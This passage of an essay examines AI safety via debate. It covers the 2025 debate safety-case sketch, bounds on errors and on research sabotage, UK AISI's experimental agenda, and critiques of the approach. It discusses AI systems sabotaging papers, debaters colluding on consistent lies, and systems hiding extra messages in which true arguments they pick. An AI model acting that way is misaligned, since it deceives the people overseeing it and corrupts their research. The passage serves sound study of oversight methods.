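M could also be wrong. An experienced researcher may know which experiment is worth running without being able to defend the choice step by step. Conversely, a false argument can look valid if a word changes its meaning from one sub-claim to the next, as "the iceberg" did in OpenAI's physics debates. Cross-examination was the remedy for this in 2020, but prover-estimator debate omits it in order to close a different gap, so the problem returns. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol can combine cross-examination with prover-estimator debate.

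Finally, M relies on human judgement and on a model that imitates it. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They would run trial debates on questions with known answers, but people might make different mistakes on questions whose answers are unknown. Nobody knows how low the error rate has to be, either.

The safety case addresses only systematic errors because it assumes random ones will cancel out during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives a reason to doubt this. For any number d, it describes problems on which the best debaters make only d mistakes while learning from a faultless judge. If k verdicts are wrong, every learning method makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d on these problems. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels it is trying to predict, k wrong labels cause only slightly more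 than k mistakes when k is large. The theorem describes specially built problems, so typical training may go better. But in another of the paper's examples, random wrong verdicts still cause at least 1.5 mistakes each on average.

### Training that continues in use

In the sketch, unlike in the 2018 design, debates about the system's answers and actions continue for as long as the company uses the system, and the system keeps being retrained on the results. This supports the third claim because new questions will differ from those in training, and without retraining the system might handle them worse.

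The argument works only where stakes are low, which means that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound on the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system. Leaving out constant factors, it is

ρk√T + ρε′T

Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions between updates, T is the total number of decisions, and ε′ is the share of errors that remain even when the debaters play well. Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision, ρk/√T + ρε′. If k is 100, the first term falls from ρ after ten thousand decisions to a tenth of ρ after a million, while the second term stays the same. Continued training can therefore correct a system that drifts, but not errors that debate fails to catch.

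### How many errors are too many?

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be. They then argue that sabotaging a paper would take at least Z bad actions, and that the system will not take that many before the next reset.

Suppose a run contains 2,000 actions, one action in a thousand is bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions (Z = 10). A run will contain two bad actions on average. If they occur independently, about one run in 20,000 will contain ten or more. But a limit on the average error rate does not make errors independent. A thousand runs contain about 2,000 bad actions, enough to put ten in each of 200 runs, so in the worst case the same error rate would allow sabotage in one run out of five.

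As further safeguards, the company in the sketch would use a paper only if it passed several debates in a row, and would reset the datacentre, which should stop errors from building up between runs. Even so, Buhl and colleagues doubt that the most dangerous systems will ever be low-stakes. They hope earlier systems, under careful conditions, could help with the research needed to make later ones safe.

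### What became of the hope of 2018

Irving and colleagues wrote that their theorem gave them hope that debate "could resolve AI alignment without sacrificing model strength". They were describing a hope, and they had just called the theorem an analogy, but the sketch is still much more modest:

| | 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Possibly far more capable than its judge | Slightly superhuman | Narrower |
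| Questions | Could include moral ones | AI research, without value judgements | Narrower |
| Stakes | No stated limit | Low | Narrower |
| Capability | About equal to a system trained without safety measures | No such claim | Dropped |
| Honesty | Both debaters try to tell the truth in equilibrium | Answers are wrong in at most a fixed share of cases near equilibrium | More precise |
| Role of one debate | Evidence about the whole tree of arguments | Nearly the same answer as M | More precise |
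| Exploration | No stated requirement | Needs a guarantee | New |
| After training | Opening answer is enough | Debate and training continue | New |

*AI safety via debate* (2018) identified the problem that the third claim addresses through continued training, but left it open. It warned that debate was not designed to cope with changes between training and use, and that developers would need other methods alongside it. It also raised the question of whether training would converge, but did not require proof that the debaters had explored enough.

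The four claims also omit the old central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The sketch requires honesty to win in equilibrium, and a protocol might achieve this without any refutation, as Li and colleagues' random sampling does.

### Where theory and experiment were to meet

UK AISI published its alignment team's research agenda in the same month as the sketch. The agenda uses safety cases to divide a large problem into smaller ones that specialists can work on separately. Pfau (2025) had presented the same plan a few weeks earlier in a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, with proofs and experiments as the two ways of checking solutions.

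The team wanted theorists to supply "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a training process produces a certain property given enough good human data, training time and model capacity. It thought experiments on current models might be too weak to justify trusting later ones, and a complete formal proof about a real system might be out of reach. Experiments would then have to show that real training meets the conditions of the proofs.

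The agenda describes three kinds of experiment. In "sandwiching", a person and a model together try to match someone with more expertise, whose answers show how well they did. But tasks that an expert can check may be unusually easy for a safety method. The second kind tests an assumption of the theory instead of the final answers. For example, researchers can change the probabilities in an argument slightly and see whether its conclusion changes, even if nobody knows whether the conclusion is true. In the third kind, one team trains a model to have a bad goal, and another team applies the safety method without knowing how the first team did it. DeepMind's test of proposers instructed to hide a mistake was a much milder version of this.

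In 2025, the agenda still listed basic questions as open, including whether prover-estimator debate works with people or current models, whether unstable arguments cause problems in practice, and whether obfuscated arguments appear in debates between AI systems. Guan and Hou's failed training runs are early and rather weak evidence on the first question.

### Objections to the method as a whole

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* questions whether the debaters should be opponents. In one example, there is a special question, whose answer the judge always reveals, and infinitely many numbered questions. The true answer to every numbered question is no, but the proposer can be sure of winning only by guessing a secret bit, which is different for each question, so at best it will lose half of these debates. If its goal is only to do as well as possible in the worst case, it can toss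 a coin on the special question every time, because it does no worse that way than it would on the numbered questions. It may then be wrong half the time forever, whereas debaters who both want to learn the truth make at most one mistake.

The example shows that a common standard of good play is too loose, but a real proposer would probably learn the special answer after one verdict. Cooperation also assumes much of what alignment is supposed to achieve. In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but objected that the two could agree on consistent lies, since the judge has no independent way to recognise honesty.

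In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) object that a correct verdict does not limit what else a debater can convey to the judge by choosing which true arguments to make. The UK AISI agenda had already listed a related problem and proposed looking for ways to make a system choose randomly among equally good answers, so that it could not use the choice for another purpose.

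A reader of the agenda did not expect debate to "pan out", but thought many of its smaller problems would be worth solving anyway. The reader was less satisfied with the agenda's treatment of systematic human error, because every error is systematic in a detailed enough model of a person. The team replied that a protocol could be built on the assumption that people are wrong about a small, unknown share of questions. It would check whether errors in that share could reverse the answer and, if so, report uncertainty. This still assumes a lot about people, as the team acknowledged, but less than assuming that their errors are unbiased.

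*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general because AI researchers tend to use them to justify a finished system, whereas in established practice a safety case guides decisions throughout a system's life. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, which specifies how to train the system both before and during deployment. But the sketch considers only a few kinds of harm, and covers only research sabotage in detail.

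Irving himself has become less confident. The 2025 sketch expressed optimism that prover-estimator debate could avoid obfuscated arguments. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said that there was still no good solution to them and that no current method of this kind definitely works at scale. By then he had co-founded Resolution, a research organisation which has a grant of up to $160 million to make alignment more reliable or find out why it is hard.

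### Easier to refute, or better protected?

The sketch can make the programme look healthier. In 2018, critics of debate had a broad claim to dispute and a list of worries. The sketch identifies which claims have to hold, what would undermine each one and where there is no evidence. This has already helped to expose a limit. Buhl and colleagues hoped for a protocol that did not need stability, but Li and colleagues' proof about sensitive arguments leaves less room for one.

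A critic can reply that each new assumption gives debate's defenders another way to explain away a failure. If a debate-trained system turns out to be dishonest, perhaps training had not converged, the debaters had not explored enough, the arguments were unstable or the judges were biased. Suppose someone gives the central claim a 50% chance and each of these four assumptions an independent 80% chance, and a trial succeeds if and only if all five hold. After a failed trial, the central claim still has a 37% chance of being true. If the trial had depended on the central claim alone, failure would have reduced that chance to zero. Irving's remark in the interview that today's models can manage only a few turns of debate provides another way to explain a failure, though it also weakens the evidence from any success with those models.

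The critic's argument is much weaker if researchers can test the assumptions separately, before the trial. They can test stability fairly well, they can partly test judges by using questions with known answers, and they have at least proposed tests for exploration. But they have no direct test of whether M would be right about questions that nobody can check, which are the questions for which developers would need debate.
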